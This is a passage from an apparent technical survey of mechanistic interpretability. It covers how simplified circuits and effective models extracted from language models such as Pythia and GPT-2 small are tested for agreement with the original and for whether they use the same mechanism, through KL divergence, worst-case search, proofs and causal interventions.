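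The method produced a program for all eight algorithmic tasks with a model that handled longer inputs, and for nine of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). It produced none for the tasks or languages without such a model. Huang and colleagues take this as support for the link between short programs and handling longer inputs.

I would discount the failures somewhat, because of how the test works. — 

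The models were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, but the programs had to match them on inputs of up to 150. If a model makes errors beyond 50 tokens, its program has to reproduce them. When Huang and colleagues required a match only at training lengths, they found programs for some of the models that had previously yielded none. Other models still yielded none, so those models' methods may be complicated even at lengths where they work.

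All of this work concerns toy models with one to four layers, each trained from scratch on one task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple program, but that it may contain such programs for individual tasks. Nobody has yet used their method to show this.

### Computed from the weights or fitted to data

Some replacements can be derived from the original model's weights alone. For L10H7, multiplying the effective embedding by the head's OV map and the unembedding gives the head's effect on every logit for each token it might attend to. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten that the head suppresses most. This calculation uses no examples, so it can't overfit to them. It can still describe situations that rarely occur, so McDougall and colleagues also checked real text and found a figure of 78.2% for cases in which the head attended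 strongly.

A different risk with a fitted replacement is that it solves part of the task itself. Suppose a researcher replaces an MLP layer in a model that has to name a later year, then trains the replacement until the model answers correctly. The replacement may learn to compare numbers even if the original layer did not. Fitting it to the layer's output is safer than fitting it to the final answers, because it then has to match hundreds of numbers instead of one token.

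Testing on held-out inputs is the usual control, but its value depends on the task. It works well for athletes' sports, because nobody can infer one player's sport from a list of other players. A fitted function that succeeds on new names must therefore be getting the sport from the rest of the model. A few names give the sport away, so the right baseline is the probe's score on plain sums of name vectors, not chance. The control works badly for comparing years, because a function that has learned to compare numbers will also succeed on new ones. García-Carrasco and colleagues' student models did well on that task without GPT-2's weights.

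For tasks like the years, a researcher can use the same control as for learned masks, which is to fit the same function inside a copy of the model with random weights. Ahmad and colleagues provide a partial substitute for this control. Their learned directions gave a much lower KL divergence than random ones or those with the largest singular values. But all of these directions came from the trained model, so the comparison shows that the choice of directions matters but doesn't establish whether the mask created some of the behaviour.

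### Whether the result is smaller

A simpler function can be larger than the component it replaces. The table that replaces Pythia's MLP 0 holds about 128 million numbers, while the layer has 52 million weights.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, met this problem on a larger scale. At Anthropic, they trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it so that every weight connects two things a person can name (tokens, positions, features or logits). The features come from a transcoder fitted to the MLP layer, as in Anthropic's replacement models, with the remaining error added back. The other connections, which they call virtual weights, are products of the original matrices. For example, the direct route from tokens and positions to logits becomes a table of 5,120 by 4,096 entries (21 million), although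 the original model stores it as two matrices of about a million numbers each and a fixed formula for positions. The rewritten model has about 331 million weights in total.

Many of these weights are by-products of fitting so many connections through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours the word ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. If most of the 331 million weights are like this, they could be removed.

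Turner and colleagues removed each of 7,765 randomly sampled weights and measured how much the loss rose. Of these weights, 47.6% helped on average. Even counting only the statistically clear cases, this implies tens of millions of helpful weights, many more than the number of parameters in the original. Most help very little, so many can be pruned with little increase in loss. Keeping only the most effective 30% raised the loss by about 0.01, and keeping 15% raised it by 0.07. But 15% is still 50 million weights, and performance suffered badly at 1%, which is roughly the original's size.

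They suspect the problem is using tokens and features as the units, and that better units would give a sparser model. That may be true, but it's still only a hope. Their count also covers everything the model does. A single narrow task should need far fewer weights, though they don't measure how many.

The rewritten model has about a hundred times as many parameters as the original, but before pruning, its description length (the number of bits needed to write it down) is less than twice the original's. This is because anyone can regenerate the virtual weights from the original matrices and the transcoder, which adds about 2.1 million numbers to the original's 2.9 million. Pruning can make the description longer, because it must then also specify which weights to keep. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights, about eight million, account for 90% of the total help. Listing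 which eight million to keep takes around 55 million bits, unless some short rule picks them out, while the original's 2.9 million parameters take 46 million bits at 16 bits each.

Someone trying to understand the model cares about the number of separate things to learn, which neither measure quite captures. Eight million weights with named inputs and outputs could be easier to understand than 2.9 million without them, if the eight million fall into a few patterns. Counting parts can also mislead, because a single part can be complicated. Huang and colleagues' program for sorting numbers is only a few lines long, but one of those lines is an MLP that they couldn't replace with a standard function, and they worked out what it does from sample inputs. A fair count would include any explanation that line still needs, along with the inputs on which the program and the model disagree.

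Comparing the sizes of two replacements makes sense only if both keep the steps one wants to understand. If small size were the only aim, a list of athletes and their sports would beat any account of how Pythia recalls each athlete's sport.

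## Does the extracted model give the same answers?

An effective model is only worth studying if it gives nearly the same answers as the original, and "nearly the same" can mean several things. An effective model could pick the right sport for every athlete but give it a much lower probability than Pythia does. It could also do well on average but fail badly on a few names, or do well on the prompts used to build it and fail on others.

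### Four ways to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of prompts on which the two models have the same top answer:

A = share of x from D with top answer of E(x) = top answer of M(x)

The share of logit difference recovered, which Wang and colleagues used to score their circuit, compares how strongly the two models prefer the right answer to one particular wrong answer. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all the permitted answers y:

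KL(M_Y(x) ‖ E(x)) = Σ_y M_Y(y | x) · ln( M_Y(y | x) / E(y | x) )

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and researchers usually report its average over prompts. The strictest kind of agreement is a bound that holds for every input in some set Z:

d(M_Y(x), E(x)) ≤ δ for every x in Z

Suppose that for some basketball player the original model's logits for basketball, baseball and football are 5, 1 and 0, and the effective model's are 1.2, 1 and 0. Both models' top answer is basketball, so if every prompt were like this, their top answers would match 100% of the time. But the original's probabilities are 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%, while the effective model's are 47%, 39% and 14%. The KL divergence is 0.63. A model whose output didn't depend on the name, and which gave each sport a probability of one third, would have a divergence of 0.97, so the effective model isn't much better.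 It recovers only 5% of the logit difference between basketball and baseball (0.2 out of 4).

The top answer can also change when the KL divergence is tiny. If the original gives two answers probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, and the effective model swaps them, the KL divergence is less than 0.00001. The logit difference ignores every answer except the two it compares. If the effective model gave basketball a logit of 5, baseball 1 and football 9, it would recover 100% of the original's difference of 4 between basketball and baseball, but its top answer would be football.

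Comparing the two models' average scores is a weaker test than any of these. Niels and Iván, in a critique of Wang and colleagues' circuit evaluation, note that its formal definition of faithfulness only requires |F(C) − F(M)| to be small, where F measures performance, such as accuracy. If two models are each right on 80% of prompts but never wrong on the same prompt, they agree on only 60%. The CodeLlama circuit from Edge Pruning is a real but milder example.

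### Adding up the errors

Extraction usually proceeds in steps, so it's useful to know how their errors combine. Let E₀ be the original model, E₁ the model after one simplification, and so on up to Eₙ. Let d_k be the share of prompts on which step k changes the top answer. Then

share of prompts on which Eₙ and M disagree ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

If the first and last models give different answers on a prompt, the answer must have changed at some step, so that prompt counts towards at least one d_k. Three steps that change 2%, 3% and 4% of answers can therefore produce at most 9% disagreement, however the steps interact.

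The true figure may be much lower, because a later step can undo an earlier one. Niels and Iván describe a toy model in which one component does the whole task and two others always output −1 and +1, which cancel. Zero-ablating the −1 component makes every answer wrong, and then zero-ablating the +1 component makes every answer right again. Each step changes 100% of answers, but the final model gives the same answers as the original. A search that ablates one component at a time and stops at the first bad result would never find this simplification.

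KL divergences don't add up in this way. Suppose one of two answers starts with a probability of 90%, drops to 50% after one step and to 10% after the next. The divergences of the two steps are 0.37 and 0.51, but the divergence between the original and final models is 1.76, twice their sum. So even if the KL divergence of each step is small, the final model still has to be measured against the original.

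Changes in accuracy can't substitute for the d_k either, because a step may correct some answers and spoil others. When Google DeepMind ablated MLP 1, accuracy after layer 6 fell from 85% to 81%, so at least 4% of answers changed. The two reduced models disagree with Pythia on 15% and 19% of the athletes, so by the additive bound they disagree with each other on at most 34%. The published accuracies don't narrow this range further.

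### Prompts the original model gets right

We could infer disagreement from accuracy in the last paragraph only because Pythia is right about every athlete in the set, so a reduced model's accuracy equals its agreement with Pythia.

Accuracy and agreement differ on prompts that the original model gets wrong. If the original outputs "baseball" for a basketball player, an effective model that outputs "basketball" gains accuracy but loses agreement, and one that also outputs "baseball" does the reverse. Such shared mistakes would be useful evidence. Two models can agree on a right answer simply because both are good at the task, but a shared wrong answer suggests that they have more in common. A set filtered to prompts the original gets right contains no such cases.

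Google DeepMind acknowledges that its filter probably let in some lucky guesses. If Pythia had answered at random for a thousand athletes, about 333 answers would have been right. The 50% threshold reduces the problem, because Pythia would seldom be that confident in a guess.

Suppose lucky guesses account for 10% of the 1,500 athletes, and the effective model matches them a third of the time, as chance would suggest. Then 85% agreement overall means about 91% agreement on the athletes whose sport Pythia recalls. But the guesses may not be random. Pythia might associate a certain surname with baseball, and an effective model that keeps the same early layers would probably make the same guess. In that case, some of the 85% doesn't come from recalling facts about individual people. The figure correctly measures agreement on these prompts, but it's less clear what it measures about recall.

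The filter probably raises agreement too. It removes the athletes about whom Pythia was wrong or unsure, and a small disturbance is enough to change the answer when the original model barely prefers one sport. The 85% may not hold for the athletes the team dropped from its initial several thousand.

There is also ordinary sampling error. If we treat the athletes as a random sample from all those who would pass the filter, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n of them is

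√( p (1 − p) / n )

The standard error for 85% of 1,500 is 0.9 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 83% to 87%. The final figure of 86% covers only two-token names, which are fewer. If there were 300, for example, the 95% interval would extend about four points either way.

Comparisons between two reduced models on the same athletes are more precise than these intervals suggest, because the two models mostly share the same easy and hard cases. The standard error of the drop from 85% to 81% is about 0.5 points if 4% of the answers changed and 1.5 points if 34% did, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance in either case.

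### The worst case

An average can hide a small group of prompts on which the reduced model fails completely. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for such prompts for three published circuits, which were the indirect-object circuit, the docstring circuit, and GPT-2 small's circuit for naming a later year. They resample-ablated everything outside each circuit. For each task, they tested all one million pairings of 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations. The table gives the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit.

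| Circuit | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 7.99 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 6.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 3.77 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the means are large. If the full model were certain of a name, the circuit would give that name a probability of 0.6% at a divergence of 5.15, and less than one in a million at 14.64.

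The indirect-object circuit does worst on the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". GPT-2 small predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit predicts "them" when the activations outside it are replaced with those from a prompt in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone. "Them" would sensibly complete that other prompt, so the parts outside the circuit evidently carry information that affects the answer.

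uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that romantic objects are common among the failures, and suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. Six of the ten worst pairs do involve a kiss or a necklace. The other four, including the very worst, involve a basketball. All ten have something else in common, which is that the right answer is a typically female name while every name in the replacement prompt is typically male. Gender may therefore matter at least as much as romance, though ten hand-picked cases can't settle it.

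For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs use the same replacement prompt, a function with parameters "file", "filename" and "files". The circuit then tends to predict "file", which doesn't appear in the prompt it should complete. The later-year circuit still gives the same top answer as the full model in all ten of its worst cases, although the divergence is above 5. Those cases combine a year late in the century, such as 1694, which has few valid endings, with activations from a prompt whose year ends in 01, for which nearly all endings are valid.

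These tests are harsher than the ones the circuits originally passed. In the earlier tests of the indirect-object circuit, for example, only the names differed in the replacement prompt. For their tests, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the place and object differ, arguing that this shouldn't matter because the published explanation of the circuit doesn't mention them. That seems fair as a test of the explanation. They also ran a version with the place and object matched. The averages improved, but the worst cases were still 15 standard deviations above the mean for indirect objects and 10 for docstrings.

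How many prompts does one need to say something reliable about the tail? Let x_p be the true value below which a share p of the divergences fall. To get a safe estimate from n independent samples, sort them and take the one at position ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, slightly higher than p itself. The chance that this value is at least x_p is

F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p)

where F(k; n, p) is the probability that at most k of n independent events happen if each has probability p. The estimate can only be too low if unusually many samples fall below x_p, and F gives the chance that this doesn't happen. With ε = 0.005, a 95% chance of bounding the 99th percentile takes 1,049 samples. For the 99.9th percentile, with ε = 0.0005 and a 99.9% chance, it takes 31,236. No number of random samples bounds the maximum, because there could always be a rarer and worse prompt.

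An effective model that uses stored constants needs no replacement prompts, so it can't fail by picking up the wrong names from one. It can still be badly wrong on a small share of prompts. In a task like the athletes one, these failures are easy to check for because there are only 1,500 prompts and each wrong answer is about a named athlete.

### New kinds of input

So far the prompts have all come from the distribution the reduced model was made for. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, examined how reduced models behave on new kinds of input that the original model handles at least partly.

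They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The training set had 200,000 strings. The test sets, of 20,000 strings each, were:

- strings whose pattern of opening and closing appeared in training, but with different bracket types (so "([])" might become "{()}");
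- strings with new patterns, divided into short and long ones;
- strings with deeper nesting than any in training.

The score counts only closing brackets that come at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket, so that a model can't do well by using only the last few characters.

The models had two layers, each with one attention head, and a 32-dimensional residual stream. They seem to work roughly as a person might design them. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second layer's head uses this depth to attend to the matching bracket.

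Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways. The low-rank proxy keeps only the few directions in which the head's queries and keys vary most. The clustered proxy replaces each query and key with the nearest of a small number of typical ones. The researchers fitted both to 1,000 training strings. The one-hot proxy gives all the attention to the position with the highest score, which requires no fitting.

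| Test strings | Original model's accuracy | Low-rank and clustered proxies | One-hot proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen patterns | 100% | close match (nearly 100% the same answers with only four dimensions) | close match |
| New patterns | nearly 100% | clearly worse than the original | close match |
| Deeper nesting | about 75% | worse than the original | slightly better than the original |

The low-rank proxy fails on new patterns that the original model handles almost perfectly, while the one-hot proxy does better than the original on deep nesting. A simplified model's performance on new inputs is therefore not a reliable lower or upper bound on the original's.

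Both errors have plausible explanations. Matching brackets are always separated by an even number of other brackets, and one of the strongest signals in the queries and keys is whether the depth is odd or even. The low-rank proxy preserves this signal but blurs finer differences between depths, so when it attends to the wrong position, that position tends to be an even number of places from the one the original attends to. Short, familiar strings have few such positions. With eight dimensions, the proxy still failed on some strings at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. The original may encode greater depths partly in directions that vary little across the training strings, which a proxy fitted to those strings would discard.

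The one-hot proxy outperforms the original for a different reason. On deep strings, the original often attends most to the correct bracket but also attends to others, which can make its answer wrong. The proxy removes this extra attention, which improves accuracy but means that the proxy no longer predicts the original's mistakes.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the low-rank test on a more realistic task, predicting the next character of code. They trained four-layer models with four heads per layer on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They then simplified one head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same on characters that the original model predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. It was not noticeably lower on Java with deeper nesting, perhaps because in real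 code the surrounding text also helps to predict a closing bracket.

The gap was small when the model had to predict spaces or Java keywords, and larger when it had to predict closing brackets or words that had occurred earlier in the function. It was largest for a single head that helps to repeat earlier words. Reducing that head's queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16 left 75% of predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages. Copying precisely from a particular place seems to need dimensions that look unnecessary on familiar text.

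Agreement was also lower overall on characters that the original model got wrong. This supports the suspicion that a set filtered for correct answers, like the athletes, makes the reduced model seem to match the original more closely than it does.

The gap was smaller on a third task, in which models translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. There was no visible gap when the new instructions used a known verb, "jump", in new combinations, and a small but consistent one when the outputs were longer than in training. So a drop in agreement on new inputs isn't inevitable. However, all these models were small, and Friedman and colleagues never simplified more than one component at a time. An effective model simplifies nearly everything at once, so its answers may differ more from the original's.

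Fitting the proxies to a wider range of inputs would probably help but wouldn't solve the problem completely. A feature can matter a great deal for rare inputs while accounting for little of the variation in the data, so a method that keeps only the directions with the most variation will still drop it.

The obvious way to test the athletes model is to try new names. Little in it was fitted to individual athletes, so there's no special reason to expect it to fail on another baseball player for whom Pythia reliably gives the right answer. It's more likely to fail on longer names, because the frozen attention patterns only make sense for two-token names, and on people who aren't athletes, because the averages stored in the model come from athletes.

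### Proofs from a simplified account

If the set of inputs is small, one can check every member. Running both models on all 1,500 athletes shows exactly how often they agree on those prompts. As the set grows, this soon becomes impossible, and a guarantee has to come from reasoning about the weights.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned an explanation of a model into such a guarantee. They trained 151 transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head, 32 dimensions and no MLP layers or normalisation. The explanation is that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4.

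A proof in their sense has two parts. One is a program C that takes the model's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights θ,

C(θ) ≤ accuracy of the model with weights θ

Running C on a particular model then proves a minimum accuracy for that model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to test explanations found by any method, because a good explanation should yield a high minimum accuracy from a short computation.

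C has to account for everything the explanation leaves out, so it gives each unexplained part whichever of its possible values does the most damage to the answer. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. If the answer is still right, it is right for every value those parts could take.

There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, and the most direct proof runs the model on all of them. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. Roughly, a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone, so it's enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Even shorter proofs use the full explanation and consider the worst case for different parts of the model separately.

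| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Minimum accuracy proven (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Worst cases taken separately, with regrouping | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Worst cases taken separately, without regrouping | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The first shortcut reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five points. After that, even small reductions in computation lower it a lot. The last two rows show the effect of regrouping, which moves whatever the parts of the model have in common into one term before looking for the worst case. Suppose two parts contribute y and −y, where y is between 0 and 10. Their sum is always zero, but their lowest values are 0 and −10, so adding the separate worst cases gives −10. Regrouping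 avoids this kind of error, and here it doubles the proven accuracy.

These bounds on the model's accuracy are also bounds on agreement. The right answer is the output of a very simple function, "take the maximum", so a proven accuracy of 95.3% means that the transformer agrees with that function on at least 95.3% of all inputs. By the additive bound, if an original and an effective model were each proven right on at least 95.3% of inputs, they would agree with each other on at least 90.6%.

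Better explanations of a model gave better bounds on its accuracy. Some of the shorter proofs approximate the head's attention scores as depending on a single direction, which corresponds to the size of the number, and then bound the remaining error. The closer this approximation was for a given model, the higher the accuracy that a proof of the same length could guarantee.

The main obstacle to proving this for larger models is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together, and simplifying the matrices separately leaves a small error in each that looks like noise. In practice these errors mostly cancel or stay small, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination. Even for a single attention head, the resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which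 made the proven accuracy worthless. A model like Pythia has a thousand heads as well as MLP layers and normalisation, and there may be no short explanation for why its errors don't build up. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to give up on proofs and settle for arguments about what typically happens.

### Circuits with guarantees in 2026

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove agreement directly, but only near chosen inputs. Given some images, they require that

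‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of one of the images

where f_G(z) is the full network's output and f_C(z) is the circuit's, with everything outside the circuit set to constants. This is the strictest of the four measures of agreement, applied to infinitely many inputs. To check it, they place the network and the circuit side by side, feed both the same input, and treat the pair as one larger network. They then use existing verification software, which calculates limits on what a network can output over a whole region, to limit the difference between the two halves.

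The search for a circuit is the usual greedy one, and it uses this condition to decide whether to remove each component. The comparison below is between testing the condition on sampled inputs and proving it.

| Images | Circuit size, sampled / proven | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Time, sampled / proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds / 50 minutes |
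| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds / 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds / 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds / 3 minutes |

The proven circuits hold in every case by construction, and need at most a few more components (neurons for the digits, convolutional filters for the rest). Surprisingly few sampled circuits hold, given that the regions contain only slightly altered versions of the same images.

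Hadad and colleagues prove a second kind of guarantee, in which the input stays fixed and the removed components can take any values they could have for a region of inputs. This partly addresses the worry about ablation methods, because the circuit's output doesn't depend much on which replacement values are used. Circuits found with mean ablation met this condition in 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the images.

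The verification software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. All four networks are small image classifiers, and the second guarantee took about 90 minutes per circuit on the largest. Closeness is also harder to define for text, because a token such as "Jordan" can't be changed slightly the way an image's pixels can. A region around the token's embedding would consist mostly of vectors that no prompt produces.

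Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do reach a language model, GPT-2 small, but they guarantee something else. Their certificate concerns which components belong to the circuit. They run a circuit search 1,000 times, each time on a random part of the example prompts or images, and keep only the components that the search selects nearly every time. They can then prove, with 99.9% confidence, that the selection would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

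r = ⌊ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p ⌋

Here p is the chance of leaving out each example in a run, and τ is the share of runs that must agree on a component. With the usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is only 1. Larger sets of examples allow more deletion, and r reached 59 in some tests.

This stability is valuable because a circuit that changes whenever someone swaps a few examples is poor evidence about the model. Certification also made the circuits smaller. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit used 13% of the connections, compared with 30% for the circuit from the ordinary search, and both were right on every test prompt. But even a perfectly stable circuit can give different answers from the full model.

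On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better. But the circuits rarely agree with the network. The two can share a right answer on at most 7% of the photographs and a wrong one on at most 6%, so they agree on at most 13%. The test also favors the circuits, because each class has its own circuit, which is tested only on photographs of that class. A "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%.

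## Does the extracted model work the way the original does?

Two networks can give the same answer to every input and still work differently. Suppose the task is to read two bits, x and y, and output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Both of these small networks do this task, where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Sum network: u = ReLU(x + y), v = ReLU(x + y − 1), output = u − 2v

Difference network: u = ReLU(x − y), v = ReLU(y − x), output = u + v

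| x, y | Sum network's u, v | Difference network's u, v | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The sum network counts how many bits are 1 without recording which bits they are, while the difference network has a separate neuron for each bit. If the difference network were an attempt to reproduce the sum network, it would match the sum network's outputs perfectly but its mechanism poorly.

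An effective model takes most of its weights from the original, which limits how differently the two can work. But ablating, freezing and summarising all change the inputs to the remaining parts, and the same weights may do something else with different inputs.

### Swapping intermediate values

The two networks behave differently when someone changes u but not v. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes such changes systematically. A researcher first states what information each part of the network carries. For each part, the researcher then randomly picks another input that agrees with the current one on that information, and substitutes the part's value on that input. If the hypothesis is right, these substitutions should preserve the output.

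Suppose u carries only the number of ones in the input. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both contain one 1, so replacing u's value on (1, 0) with its value on (0, 1) should not change the output. In the sum network, u and the output both stay at 1, which is consistent with the hypothesis. In the difference network, both drop from 1 to 0, so the hypothesis is false for that network.

Ordinary resample ablation is the special case in which the hypothesis is that a component carries nothing relevant, so its value can be replaced with the one from any other prompt. At the other extreme, the hypothesis that u carries both x and y can't fail, because u can only be replaced with itself. Passing the test is therefore strong evidence only if the hypothesis ruled out a lot.

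Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares a network with an algorithm by making the same change in both. Take two inputs, a base b and a source s. Run the network N on the base, but give one part h the value it has on the source. Do the same in the algorithm A with the variable V that supposedly corresponds to h. The results should match:

N(b; h ← h(s)) = A(b; V ← V(s)) for every b and s

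For example, suppose the algorithm sets P to 1 if only x is 1, sets Q to 1 if only y is 1, and adds them, and suppose we pair P with u. With base (1, 1) and source (1, 0), the algorithm's P becomes 1, Q stays at 0, and the answer is 1. The difference network also gives 1, and it matches the algorithm for all 16 pairs of inputs. The sum network gives 1 − 2 = −1, so it doesn't implement this algorithm with u in the role of P.

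The same kind of swap can measure mechanism agreement between an original model M and an effective model E. If h is a step they share, the disagreement is

average over b and s of d( M_Y(b; h ← h_M(s)), E(b; h ← h_E(s)) )

In the athlete model, one could take the residual stream at the end of "George Brett" as it enters MLP 5 and put it into a run on "Tim Duncan". The effective model must then output "baseball", because nothing else in it depends on the name. Pythia might not, because its attention heads could bring "Tim" to the surname's position again in later layers, or read the sport from an earlier token. Swapping only the output of MLP 4 would test more specifically whether that layer makes the same contribution in both models.

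Causal abstraction requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm will fit. Suppose a hidden layer just stores x and y. A flexible map can compute a variable P, defined as "x and not y", from the stored bits. When an intervention swaps the value of P, the map can select any hidden state that leads to the required answer. The intervention succeeds even though the map, not the network, computed P.

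Allowing only linear maps closes the loophole, but it assumes that networks store their variables linearly. A network that used P but stored it in some other form would fail the test. Effective models partly avoid this problem because they keep parts of the original. MLP 4 in the effective model corresponds to MLP 4 in the original, so nobody has to search for a map. The problem returns where a fitted function has replaced several layers.

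### Six circuits and three strict tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) listed properties that a circuit should have if it is the part of the model that does the task, and tested six circuits for them. They didn't try to identify the algorithm each circuit implements.

The equivalence test compares scores. On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better:

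|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε

Here Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's. With ε = 0.1, as in the experiments, the circuit has to score higher than the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts.

The independence test ablates the circuit and compares the scores of what remains with the full model's scores. If the circuit performed all of the computation for the task, the two sets of scores should be statistically independent. If the remainder still scores higher on the prompts where the full model scores higher, it has kept some information about the task.

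The minimality test is used to find connections that the circuit doesn't need. Removing any connection changes the score a little, so Shi and colleagues needed to know how big a change is negligible. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections, and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this up to 10,000 times per circuit. Removing a connection that the circuit needs should change the score more than at least 90% of these random removals did.

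| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits are known to be correct, so their passing suggests that the tests are reasonable. The induction and docstring circuits come from small transformers. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, a real pretrained model, fail every test.

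Failing the equivalence test isn't very damning. A circuit that scored a hair lower than the model on every prompt would fail, while one that won half the time and lost half the time by huge margins would pass. Independence matters more for extraction. When a circuit fails it, some of the task's computation lies outside the circuit, and an effective model made from the circuit alone would leave that out. (A pass means less. It shows only that the test found no dependence, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often it overlooks one.)

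Both circuits are far from minimal. About half the connections in the later-year circuit and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit can be removed without making either circuit match the model less closely.

The circuits do better when compared with random ones. The indirect-object and later-year circuits match the model more closely than random circuits containing 90% of its connections, and the other two match it more closely than random circuits containing 30%. Ablating any of the four also did more damage than ablating the same number of random connections outside it. Shi and colleagues conclude that the circuits are far from random subnetworks, though not ideal.

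People should be careful about treating ablation as proof of importance. For the two GPT-2 circuits, when the replacement activations came from an altered prompt, ablating the entire model changed the output less than ablating only the circuit. This didn't happen with zero ablation. A plausible reason is that a model running entirely on the altered prompt is at least in a consistent state, whereas ablating only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts.

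### Running on a backup

The independence failures may occur because other components can do the same job. Some of these components do little until another is ablated. McGrath and colleagues described this in 2023 as the Hydra effect, in which later attention heads increase their contributions to partly compensate for an important head that has been ablated. Wang and colleagues had already seen something similar in GPT-2 small, where backup heads copy the right name when the heads that normally do so are ablated.

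This self-repair can mislead a search. Suppose a main head adds 3 to the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and a backup adds 0.5. Ablating the main head raises the backup's contribution to 2.5, so the logit difference falls by only 1 rather than 3. A search that allows this loss deletes the main head and then has to keep the backup. The extracted model gets the right names from a component that contributes little in the original.

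The difference would show up in the heads' outputs. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) reports that in the intact GPT-2, the main name-copying heads add 3.58 to the logit difference and the backups add only 0.43. An extracted model that got most of its logit difference from the backups would be doing something GPT-2 doesn't ordinarily do. A simple check, which needs no hypothesis about what the components mean, is to run both models on the same prompts and compare the output of each retained component.

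The check is worth running on the athlete model too. Its MLP layers 2 to 6 receive a vector that lacks the prompt-specific outputs of MLP 1 and the later attention heads. If these layers write nearly the same vectors as they do in Pythia, the athlete model is probably using Pythia's own lookup. If they write quite different vectors and still produce the right sport, they are compensating for the missing outputs.

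### Many circuits for one task

Several different circuits can also fit the evidence in the unablated model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed this in MLPs trained on Boolean functions, like the one at the start of this section, that were small enough to check every candidate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: a single network had multiple circuits that made no errors, a single circuit had multiple interpretations, and multiple algorithms passed the test of causal alignment. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. The problem is called non-identifiability, meaning that even complete data about a network's behaviour wouldn't be enough to single out one explanation.

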